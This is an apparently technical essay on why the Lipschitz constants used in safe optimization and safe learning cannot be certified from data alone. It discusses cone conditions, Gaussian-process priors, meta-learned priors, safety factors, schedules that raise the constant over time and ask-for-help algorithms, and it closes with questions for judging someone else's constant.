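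*The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms: Cones, Not Balls* (Clancy, Ding and colleagues, 2013) uses the same factor in software that must approximate a function to a guaranteed accuracy. The paper measures slopes relative to the straight line between the function's endpoints, which makes no difference for the test function because its endpoints have equal values. The balls and cones in the title are two kinds of assumption. A ball contains all functions whose roughness is at most a fixed number, such as L ≤ 50. A cone contains all functions whose roughness by one measure is at most a fixed multiple of their roughness by a weaker measure. Multiplying a function by 10 can push it out of a ball but never out of a cone, so an engineer who assumes a cone does not need to know the function's scale in advance.

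The number κ limits how narrow the steepest feature can be, because the slope needs a distance of at least 1/κ to fall from L to zero. For the test function, 1/κ is 0.16. Clancy and colleagues likewise describe the inverse of their cone constant as a length scale for possible spikes.

The spike violates the condition. With rounded corners, its slope climbs from near zero at the foot to at least 50,000 and returns to zero at the peak, all within 0.00001. The second derivative must therefore reach at least about 200,000 times the steepest slope. An engineer who assumes κ = 2π and misses the spike gets a bound of 0.670 when the true constant is 50,000. If she assumes κ = 200,000, the sharper formula works only for spacings below 0.00001, and a grid that fine always has a point on the spike.

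The vibrating shaft shows why a width can be easier to justify than a slope. Near resonance κ is about 2.6/ζ, or 260 for 1% damping. With that κ, readings taken every 0.4% of the resonant speed bound L to within about a factor of two. If the true damping is half the assumed value, κ is too low by a factor of two, but the slope predicted by the physical formula is too low by a factor of four. The error in κ is smaller because κ depends only on the width of the peak, and the readings supply the height.

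### What the ratio condition still leaves open

Data can refute a value of κ but cannot confirm it. Clancy and colleagues compute a lower estimate of the largest second derivative from the differences between neighbouring slopes and derive the smallest cone constant compatible with the readings. For the test function at eleven points, this constant is 4.7, so the data rule out κ = 4 but not κ = 5, which is also too low.

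If one of the eleven readings falls on the peak of the spike, the smallest κ compatible with the data rises to 9.8, and the engineer learns that κ = 2π was wrong. Clancy and colleagues suggest doubling the compatible value in such cases, which gives κ = 19.6 and a bound of about 270. That bound is still too low by a factor of 185.

Clancy and colleagues tested the related condition for integrals on 10,000 random bumps, the narrowest about a thousandth as wide as the widest. With initial cone constants of 10, 100 and 1,000, their algorithm returned a wrong integral without warning for 75%, 42% and 12% of the bumps. It was correct for every function that satisfied the final condition and stayed within the computing budget. Two standard MATLAB routines failed without warning on 92% and 81% of the bumps. Clancy and colleagues accept that any algorithm of this kind can fail on a spiky function,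 but they criticize the standard routines for lacking a theory that identifies which property of the function caused the failure.

The bound also avoids a limitation of balls, which is that a fixed assumption such as L ≤ 50 keeps confidence bands wide even when the function turns out to be gentle. Clancy and colleagues explain that adapting to the data brings no significant advantage under general conditions, one of which is that the set of allowed functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. Their cone is not convex. For κ = 10, adding a narrow bump to a large one-cycle sine wave can give a function that satisfies the condition, and so can adding it to the same wave upside down. The average of those two functions is the bump alone, which violates the condition.

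Measurement errors weaken the result. If each reading may be off by E, the engineer has to add 2E/s to D before applying the formula, so beyond some point spacing the readings more closely makes the bound worse.

The points must also cover the whole region of interest, even though some of it may be unsafe to test. Suppose again that the accident risk is flat up to a setting of 0.8 and then rises with a slope of 0.5, and that the slope builds up over a distance of 0.1. The condition then holds with κ = 10. Readings from below 0.8 give D = 0, so the formula returns an upper bound of 0. This bound is wrong even though κ is correct, because the formula covers only the region between the readings.

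### Functions made from known ingredients

An engineer may know that the unknown function is a weighted sum of finitely many known basis functions. *Cautious optimization via data informativity* (Cortés and Eising, 2023) assumes this, along with a known limit on the noise. It keeps every choice of weights compatible with the readings and accepts a conclusion only if it holds for all of them. These weights form a bounded set exactly when the tried inputs are varied enough to tell the basis functions apart. From this set, the paper derives conditions under which the data certify a Lipschitz constant.

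Suppose an engineer knows that the hazard score has the form a + b sin(2πx) + c cos(2πx). Its Lipschitz constant is 2π√(b² + c²). A least-squares fit to ten readings at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, each with an error of at most 0.001, determines √(b² + c²) to within 0.0013. For the test function, the certified upper bound lies between 0.628 and 0.645, whatever the errors are within that limit. Ten noisy readings give a better bound than 101 exact ones did under the ratio condition, because the assumption is much stronger.

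The assumption is also easier to violate. For example, no choice of a, b and c produces the spike. Cortés and Eising note that engineers cannot always write the function in terms of their chosen basis and must account for the resulting mismatch.

A band limit is a weaker assumption of the same type. It allows any sum of a constant and waves with at most N full cycles over the interval. By Bernstein's inequality, the slope of such a function is at most 2πN times its largest departure from any fixed level. If the ten readings above are exact, that departure is at most 1/cos(πN/10) times the largest departure among the readings. For the test function, this bounds the slope by 0.628 when N = 1 and by 7.7 when N = 4. There is no bound when N = 5, because a wave with five cycles can pass through zero at all ten points and have any height between them. A band limit that allowed the spike would have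 to allow more than 30,000 cycles.

A filter in front of a sensor justifies a band limit on the recorded signal, but not on the pressure or force that the sensor measures, which may still jump. Applying the filter's limit to the physical quantity is the same mistake as using a neural network's constant for the real hazard.

Self-similarity, another shape condition, requires roughness at fine scales to show up in some form at coarser scales. Statisticians use it to justify confidence bands that adapt to smooth functions. For slopes, one could assume that each halving of the spacing raises the steepest observed slope, D, by at most half as much as the previous halving did. On the test function, D is 0.588 at a spacing of 0.1 and 0.618 at 0.05, a rise of 0.030. Under this assumption, all further halvings together add at most another 0.030, so L is at most 0.648. The spike violates the assumption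 because it doesn't affect D until a reading lands on it.

### Experience with related tasks

A company that has installed many similar machines may know their constants. Suppose a new machine is exchangeable with m earlier ones, meaning that shuffling the machines would not change the joint distribution of their constants. Each of the m + 1 machines is then equally likely to have the largest constant, so the new machine's constant exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(m + 1). Keeping this probability to 1% requires 99 earlier machines. The argument needs no assumption about the distribution of the constants beyond exchangeability. The simulated norms of Tokmak and colleagues rely on the same symmetry, with simulated functions in place of earlier machines.

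The 1% is an average over the choice of earlier machines as well as the new one. If the company takes the largest of 99 constants once and applies it to thousands of new machines, there is about a 5% chance that more than 3% of them will have larger constants. The company therefore needs data from more earlier machines to set a limit for its whole fleet than to set one for its next installation.

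The ranking also requires the true constants of the earlier machines, which are as hard to bound as the new machine's. If technicians estimated each constant from the steepest slope between eleven readings, the symmetry applies only to the estimates. It shows that the new machine's estimate, computed in the same way, will probably not exceed the largest of the other 99, but all 100 machines could have a spike that every estimate misses. The argument works best when the earlier machines are simulators, or retired equipment that the company can test until it breaks.

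Exchangeability fails when something sets the new machine apart, and the 99 earlier constants do not show this. For example, a customer may order a new model because the old one could not reach a high speed, or a factory may move from a dry climate to a wet one.

Data from earlier tasks can also help choose a statistical model rather than a single constant. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) use such data to choose the length scale and variance of a Gaussian process kernel, because too long a length scale or too small a variance makes the error bands too narrow. They assume that the functions behind the earlier data sets are representative of the new one, for instance because all are independent draws from one random process. The earlier data may come from previous safe-optimization runs on the same robot under different conditions.

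For each earlier task, they fit the model to the first reading and predict the rest, then repeat with the first two readings, and so on. At each of 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%, they check whether at least that share of the predicted readings falls inside the band. The settings must pass every check on every task. This test is strict because the last reading of each task has to fall inside the 80% band. Among the settings that pass, they choose the one with the smallest average standard deviation, since very wide bands would pass but give the optimizer no useful information.

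Each check requires many model fits, so they use a search that relies on monotonicity. The standard deviation and the pass rate both rise with the variance and fall with the length scale, so one setting that fails rules out all settings with a smaller variance and a longer length scale. For one level of accuracy, the search is guaranteed to need at most 27 trials, while a grid would need 81. They note that the pass rate's dependence on the length scale is an empirical pattern that holds in almost all cases, not a theorem.

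The next step is to learn a whole prior from the earlier tasks, using F-PACOH, a method introduced in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*. Neural networks provide the prior's mean and kernel. They are trained to fit the earlier data, with a penalty for differing from a plain Gaussian process at randomly chosen inputs. Where earlier data are scarce, the learned prior stays close to the plain one and keeps its uncertainty high. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that if the plain process is overconfident, optimization with the learned prior will most likely be unsafe too, so they choose the plain process's settings first. With the learned priors, existing safe-optimization methods needed fewer trials on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, and were no less safe.

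The checks test the model only at recorded inputs. If the earlier data came from cautious runs, every held-out reading also comes from inputs that the operators considered safe, and the model may be well calibrated there but overconfident just outside. Earlier tasks therefore give good evidence about ordinary variation between machines but much weaker evidence about hazards that the operators avoided.

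### A prior over functions

In the Bayesian approach, an engineer describes her uncertainty as a probability distribution over functions and derives the constant from it. Lederer and colleagues assume that the unknown function is a random sample from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. A sample's slope is also a Gaussian process, so the kernel determines how steep the sample is likely to be. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sample's Lipschitz constant is at most an explicit number computed from the kernel, the size of the domain and δ.

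For a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on the interval from 0 to 1, their formula bounds the Lipschitz constant by 112 at 99% confidence. A bound based on how often a sample's slope is expected to cross a given level is about 3.6 at the same confidence. Under the LoSBO rule, a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.083 with the tighter bound and only 0.0027 with the looser one.

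A loose Lipschitz constant has little effect on the error band that Lederer and colleagues build. They bound the prediction error on a fine grid and use the constant only to cover the gaps between grid points. If the constant is 1,000 times larger, a grid 1,000 times finer compensates. With a 1% error probability, refining the spacing from 0.0001 to 0.0000001 raises the multiplier on the standard deviation only from 5.3 to 6.4. The constant affects the band through a logarithm, whereas in LoSBO the certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

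This approach also removes the need for a kernel norm. Lederer and colleagues point out that the space of functions with a finite norm is usually small compared with the range of functions the Gaussian process can approximate. They also criticize earlier work that used the Lipschitz constant of the Gaussian process's prediction as the function's own constant. The prediction is smoother than the functions it averages, so its constant is too low.

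All of this assumes that the function is a sample from that process. The 99% refers mainly to the imagined draw of the function, whereas SafeOpt treats the function as fixed and attaches its probabilities to the noise, as Fiedler and colleagues stress. Lowering the error probability from 1% to one in a million raises the bound only from 112 to 115, because a Gaussian process gives almost no probability to extreme slopes. Under the kernel above, the slope at any point has a standard deviation of 1, so the probability of a slope of at least 50,000 is about 1 divided by a number with more than 500 million digits.

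Few engineers would claim such certainty that a machine has no narrow hazard. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a spike does not hold this prior, and she should add 0.001 to the error probability of any conclusion she draws from it. Usually the kernel is chosen for convenience, and nobody has examined what it implies about rare, steep features. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) still describes the reliance of existing error bounds on prior knowledge, which many real tasks may lack, as an open challenge.

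### Whether the circle breaks or widens

Outside knowledge also came from data. Engineers know how hard cars can brake from road tests of tyres, and they trust the law of motion because centuries of experiments support it. If no finite set of measurements can bound a constant, how could other measurements do it?

David Hume raised the general form of this problem in the eighteenth century. Past experience supports a prediction only if the future resembles the past, and any argument from experience for that resemblance already assumes it. The impossibility theorem is similar, since readings at tried inputs give no information about untried ones without an assumption that connects them. The braking figure has the same problem, because "at least 5 metres per second squared on every road this car will use" is a claim about the minimum over all conditions, including untested ones. No finite number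 of brake tests can establish it, for the same reason that no finite number of measured slopes can establish the steepest one. An engineer can defend the figure with the chemistry of rubber, but the chemistry then needs a justification too.

Philosophers who hold a material theory of induction reply that such inferences don't all need to be justified by one universal rule, because particular facts about a subject justify particular inferences within it. Measuring the density of one bar of pure copper tells us the density of copper in general, because pure copper has the same composition everywhere, but measuring one plank of oak tells us much less about oak, because wood varies with growth and moisture. We measured one sample of each, so the difference comes from what we already know about copper and wood. On this view, readings of a hazard score cannot justify a constant without a fact of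 this kind.

The facts that justify a constant rest on further inferences, which need further facts. Critics object that this chain either never ends or loops back on itself. Defenders answer that scientific knowledge is more like a web, in which results support one another and none has to come first. The theorem does not settle this dispute, because it shows only that justifying a constant requires some fact from outside the data.

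Outside knowledge does not remove the circularity, but it can still help a great deal by making dangerous experiments unnecessary, and these may be the most informative ones. In the vibrating shaft example, a technician can tap the shaft with a hammer while the machine stands still, record how quickly the ringing dies away, and calculate the damping ratio. This gives an upper estimate of how steeply the vibration can rise near the resonance, without running the motor there. The engineer still assumes that the damping does not fall when the shaft turns and that there is no second resonance nearby.

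Testing cannot prove an assumption, but some assumptions are tested far more than others. Thousands of cars brake on dry asphalt every day, and if their deceleration often fell to 3 metres per second squared, drivers and manufacturers would notice. Nobody outside one laboratory could notice a spike in one controller's hazard score. By the same standard, a κ or a kernel that an engineer chose because it made the bound usable has hardly any support, even though the theorem that uses it is exact.

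Agreement between sources helps only if they can fail separately. A physical formula may give a constant of 3, while the largest constant among 99 earlier cars is 2.6. If all 99 cars ran in summer, ice would invalidate both numbers. Similarly, one misunderstanding can cause separately written programs to fail together.

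## Acting on a constant that may be wrong

An engineer may use all the available outside knowledge and still have a constant that nobody can certify. She can multiply it by a safety factor, test it against each new measurement, raise it on a schedule, or choose a method that does not take it as input. None of these options certifies the constant as an upper bound, but they fail in different circumstances, and some have much greater drawbacks than others.

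### Safety factors

Under the LoSBO rule, multiplying the constant by c divides the certified radius by c. Eleven exact readings of the test function that miss the spike give a steepest slope of 0.588. With that slope as the constant, the reading at x = 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.51. Doubling the constant reduces the radius to 0.26, and multiplying it by 10 reduces the radius to 0.051. The certificate is valid only if the true constant is at most c times the estimate, so with the spike present c would have to be at least 85,000.

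Multiplying the Lipschitz constant by a safety factor c shrinks the volume of the ball that each reading certifies by a factor of c^d, where d is the number of settings. With five settings, doubling the constant makes the ball 32 times smaller, and multiplying it by 10 makes it 100,000 times smaller.

A large factor can also put safe settings permanently out of reach. Suppose the method starts at 0.5 on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. With a factor of up to 34, it can still reach every setting of the test function. With a factor of 40, it never gets below 0.38, because the margin near the function's peak becomes too small to certify the next grid point. Above 51, it cannot leave its starting point. Yang and colleagues face the same trade-off. They advise choosing a value at or above the true constant, but a larger value rules out fewer possible next states, so exploration may stop in a smaller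 region. Once it stops, they say, the agent cannot safely go further without more knowledge about the system's continuity.

The effect of a safety factor depends on how the method uses the constant. A safety factor makes LoSBO much more cautious, but it widens the error band of Lederer and colleagues only slightly, because the band depends on the constant only through a logarithm. An engineer who trusts their Gaussian-process prior can therefore use a generous factor with this band.

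Structural engineers can justify their safety factors by loading sample beams until they break and measuring how much the strengths vary. Hardly anyone has a comparable record of how far true Lipschitz constants exceed the steepest observed slopes, since that would require systems whose true constants are known. For exact readings a distance s apart, however, the ratio condition implies that a factor of 1/(1 − κs/2) is enough. For the test function, this factor is 1.46 with eleven points and 1.03 with 101, so the proof justifies a fixed factor of 1.1 with 101 points but not with eleven.

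### Testing the constant as data arrive

Two readings are enough to refute an assumed constant L. If no measurement error exceeds E, and

|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E > L · |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

then the noise-corrected slope between them exceeds L, and so does the true constant. The check costs almost nothing, so a method can run it on every new reading against all the earlier ones. Noise limits what it can detect at short range. A true slope L′ is certain to trigger it only if the slope persists over a distance greater than 4E/(L′ − L). With E = 0.001 and an assumed constant of 0.647, a true slope of 1.3 has to persist for about 0.006.

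An engineer may learn that her constant is wrong only when an accident happens. Suppose she has one exact reading, 0.2 at x = 0.5, and assumes L = 0.647. The hazard at 0.7 should then be at most 0.329, well under the limit of 0.5, so she tries a setting that happens to lie on the spike. A reading below 0.329 doesn't show that the constant is wrong, a reading between 0.329 and 0.5 shows it without harm, and a reading above 0.5 shows it only once the accident has happened. These outcomes cover about 45%, 34% and 21% of the spike's width, respectively.

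A measurement can show that L is too small before the hazard passes the safety limit only if the largest hazard that L allows is below that limit. At 0.7 the gap between the two is 0.171. The gap narrows as the method moves further from its measured points, and it is zero at the edge of the safe set, where L allows a hazard of exactly 0.5, so any hazard there that refutes L is already over the limit. This also holds with noise, because a reading must then exceed 0.5 + E to refute L, which puts the true hazard above 0.5. A method that expands its safe set by trying settings on its edge therefore gets no warning before the limit is passed if the hazard rises faster than assumed.

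Engineers can keep some margin by certifying settings with cL, where c > 1, and raising an alarm when the data contradict L. Every trial before the alarm then leaves at least (1 − 1/c) of the margin at the measured point, or half of it when c = 2.

A cap on the step size helps in the same way when the hazard rises gradually. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 up to x = 0.8 and then climbs with a slope of 3, crossing the limit at 0.9. With L = 0.647, a reading at 0.8 certifies everything up to 1, and a trial at 0.95 would cause an accident. If the method never moves more than 0.05 beyond its last reading, its readings refute L before the hazard exceeds about 0.38. But this works only because the ramp is wider than the step. The cap does not protect against a spike that fits between two readings, so relying on it means assuming that dangerous rises have a minimum width.

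When data refute the constant, the settings that the method certified with it lose their certificates, although the results for settings it has already tried remain known. The slope that refuted the old constant becomes the new lower estimate, and the engineer again has to decide how far above that estimate to set the new constant.

When a trial reveals only whether a catastrophe happened, no intermediate reading can serve as a warning, and only catastrophes can refute the constant.

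Fiedler and colleagues point out that the factor setting the width of SafeOpt's error band is the main safety mechanism, so users cannot tune it by seeing when it fails. They contrast this with tasks where a crash only spoils a run. A robot that falls over without damage can learn from the fall, and an algorithm designed to tolerate a few crashes may find a better policy than one that avoids them all. In such tasks, it is acceptable to learn late that a constant was wrong.

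### Raising the constant on a schedule

Instead of waiting for a refutation, a method can raise its assumed constant as time passes. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, do this for the kernel norm and the length scale together. Their algorithm, A-GP-UCB, extends a standard optimizer that always tries the input with the highest upper limit on its error band. It starts with guesses ℓ₀ and B₀ and uses, in round t,

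ℓₜ = ℓ₀/g(t) and Bₜ = b(t) · g(t)^d · B₀,

where g and b are increasing functions and d is the number of settings. Shorter length scales admit rougher functions. They also raise the norm of every function already in the space, which is why g appears in the formula for the norm bound as well.

Berkenkamp and colleagues explain why fitting these quantities to data is not enough. Samples from a typical Gaussian process vary at a similar rate everywhere, so the model infers the roughness of the whole function from whichever part has been measured. Their example function is almost a straight line except for one bump, which contains the maximum. Fitting to measurements from the straight part gives length scales much longer than the true one. The confidence band then excludes the bump, and the optimizer settles on the wrong peak.

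The guarantee concerns regret, which is the difference between the best possible value and the value at the input tried, added up over all rounds. With high probability, the total regret after t rounds is at most

2B · t₀ + S(t),

where B bounds the true norm, t₀ is the first round in which both assumed values have passed the true ones, and S(t) grows more slowly than t if g and b grow slowly enough. The average regret per round therefore tends to zero. Before round t₀ the band need not contain the function at all, and the proof simply charges the largest possible loss for each of those rounds.

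The first phase can be long. One schedule they allow is g(t) = log t. If the initial length scale is 1 and the true one is 0.1, g has to reach 10, which takes about 22,000 rounds. This is too slow when trials are expensive, so they also propose rules that make g grow faster whenever the estimated regret falls below a chosen target. In a test with these length scales, the faster schedules found good inputs almost as quickly as an optimizer given the true values. A method that averaged over length scales inferred from the data overestimated them by a factor of about two and stayed at a local optimum.

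A finite number of bad rounds barely affects an optimizer's long-run average performance, but when safety matters, any one of them could cause an accident. Nobody can tell when the bad rounds are over, because the round t₀ at which they end depends on the unknown constants. The algorithm also recovers from a bad guess by exploring places its earlier model had dismissed. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that an optimizer must eventually explore the entire input space to avoid getting stuck, but a safe method must stay out of parts of it. Fiedler and colleagues set such schemes aside because they might sample unsafe inputs.

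Raising the constant over time would also give a safe method the least protection at the start, when the user knows least about the function. Suppose a LoSBO user starts with L = 0.588 and doubles it every ten trials. The constant passes 50,000 after 170 trials, but the reading at 0.5 certifies x = 0.7 from the start. On the grid with a spacing of 0.01, the search can no longer certify any new setting after 70 trials, so the highest constants apply only after the search has stopped. Starting high and lowering the constant would be safer, but the user would need an upper bound from the data to lower it.

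### Asking for help instead

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues takes no regularity constant as input. It relies on a mentor who can show the right action in any situation, and on an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. For some L and every pair of situations,

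|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · |x − x′|.

Copying the action the mentor would take in a situation 0.01 away reduces safety by at most 0.01 · L. The condition limits the harm from copying an action, rather than the change in risk from one situation to the next. It holds if the mentor always acts optimally and μ is Lipschitz.

The user fixes the number of rounds T in advance and supplies a class of policies that includes the mentor's policy. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It works as follows, where n is the dimension of the situation and ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)).

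1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy according to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
3. If that action is unfamiliar here, it asks the mentor. An action counts as unfamiliar when the agent has no stored answer recommending it from a situation within distance ε^(1/n). The agent stores the new answer.
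4. If the action is familiar, the agent takes it.

The random questions limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and the distance check limits the loss from each mistake to L · ε^(1/n). For n = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the agent asks at random in 10% of rounds and treats an answer as transferable within a distance of 0.0001.

The regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues prove that its expected value is at most a constant times

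(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T.

Here d is the VC dimension of the candidate policies, which measures how varied they are. It is the largest number of situations in which they can produce every combination of two actions. σ measures how spread out the situations are, with no region more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The whole risk tends to zero as the planned horizon grows, because an agent that plans for more rounds is stricter from the first round. An agent planning for a thousand rounds accepts answers from a hundred times further away than one planning for a million.

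The algorithm can run without knowing L, but calculating a risk from the bound requires it. With every constant other than T and n set to 1, the bound is about 0.14 for n = 1 and a million rounds. The more general theorem behind it contains a second logarithm that is missing from the final statement. Including it would raise the figure to about 1.3, which gives no information because a difference between probabilities cannot exceed 1. For n = 10, even the stated bound exceeds 1 until T is about 10⁴², while a machine making a billion decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶. The bound stays above 0.1 until T is about 10⁶⁷.

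The required horizon is also very sensitive to L. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling L multiplies the number of rounds needed for the same bound by 2^(2n+1), which is 8 for n = 1 and about two million for n = 10. An engineer who does not know L cannot tell how long the horizon must be, just as the user of a consistent estimator cannot tell when it has converged.

These are worst-case upper bounds, and real performance may be much better. In ten dimensions, the algorithm asks the mentor at random in about 72% of a million rounds, so the agent mostly does what the mentor tells it. This is safe if the mentor is safe, but it saves little supervision.

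The spike is still a problem. Suppose the agent can run the machine or stop it, stopping is always safe, and the risk of running climbs from 0 at the spike's edge to 1 at its centre. Then L is 100,000. In a million uniformly random rounds, about 20 situations fall on the spike. The agent asks at random about only two of them, and for most of the others it would probably copy "run" from a neighbour. The theorem still holds, but its bound is about 14,000 for a million rounds and falls to 0.1 only after some 10²³ rounds.

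The guarantee here depends heavily on limiting the class of policies, much as other guarantees depend on L. Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any agent whose rate of asking tends to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if it knows L and all the situations in advance. Their proof divides the interval into many small sections and assigns each a right action independently of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times in a million rounds. The agent has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrongly in about half of them. Each wrong action lowers the chance of surviving that round by at most 0.00005, but some 450,000 of them leave an overall survival chance of about 1 in 77,000. The user therefore has to know that the right behaviour is reasonably simple, for example that the mentor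 stops above one threshold and runs below it.

The guarantee above does not cover how well the agent does its job. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Their local generalization assumption also requires that copying an action from a nearby state change the probabilities of the next state at most in proportion to the distance. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward against the mentor and how often it asks for help both tend to zero.

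Their method can wrap the distance check around any learning algorithm that performs well when mistakes are recoverable. The new bound on the total loss of safety is

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

again up to a constant. With everything else set to 1, this gives 0.47 for n = 1 and a million rounds, compared with 0.14 before. It improves on the earlier bound when situations are concentrated, because 1/σ is now added instead of multiplying everything. With σ = 0.01 and 10¹² rounds, the new bound is 0.13 and the old one 0.28. L still multiplies the whole expression.

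The follow-up describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. In high dimensions, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. The agent must also compute distances between situations perfectly, which the paper compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. It gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps for spots over 3 millimetres, then spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres are not similar, and a good encoding would place them far apart. The agent needs only the distances, not the encoding itself, but whoever builds the distance measure must know where the risk jumps or have some other reason to believe that the measure separates such cases. Scaling distances so that L is small is another way of supplying the regularity constant.

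### Questions for judging someone else's constant

A regularity constant usually appears in a safety case as a single number in a list of assumptions. These questions help establish how reliable that number is.

1. Which function does the constant describe, and how does it measure distance? A constant for a simulator or a fitted network does not automatically apply to the machine. The units matter too, since a constant of 4 for a setting that runs from 0 to 1 becomes 0.04 if the same setting runs from 0 to 100.

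2. Where did the data come from? Readings from cautious operation say little about the settings that operators avoided. Thousands of pairs of readings may come from fewer than a hundred measurements, or from one recorded run.

3. Is the number a lower estimate? The steepest slope and the interpolant's norm from exact readings both are, and multiplying either by 1.1 does not make it an upper bound.

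4. Which assumption turns it into an upper bound? The supplier should be able to state one that would be false if the spike were there, such as "no rise of 0.5 takes place over less than 0.01". If the stated assumptions are all compatible with the spike, the number cannot be an upper bound.

5. What evidence supports that assumption? A long run without accidents is weak evidence if the run would probably have looked the same with a constant ten times larger. Bench tests of a component, or a mechanism that physically limits the rate of change, can be much stronger, provided that they apply under the conditions of use.

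6. What happens if the constant is too small by a factor of ten? Under the LoSBO rule, a reading of 0.2 with a limit of 0.5 would certify settings where the hazard could be as high as 3.2. For the ask-for-help algorithm with n = 1, the same risk bound would take at least 1,000 times as many rounds. The answer should also say whether anyone would notice the error before an accident, which depends on how close to the edge of the safe set the system operates.
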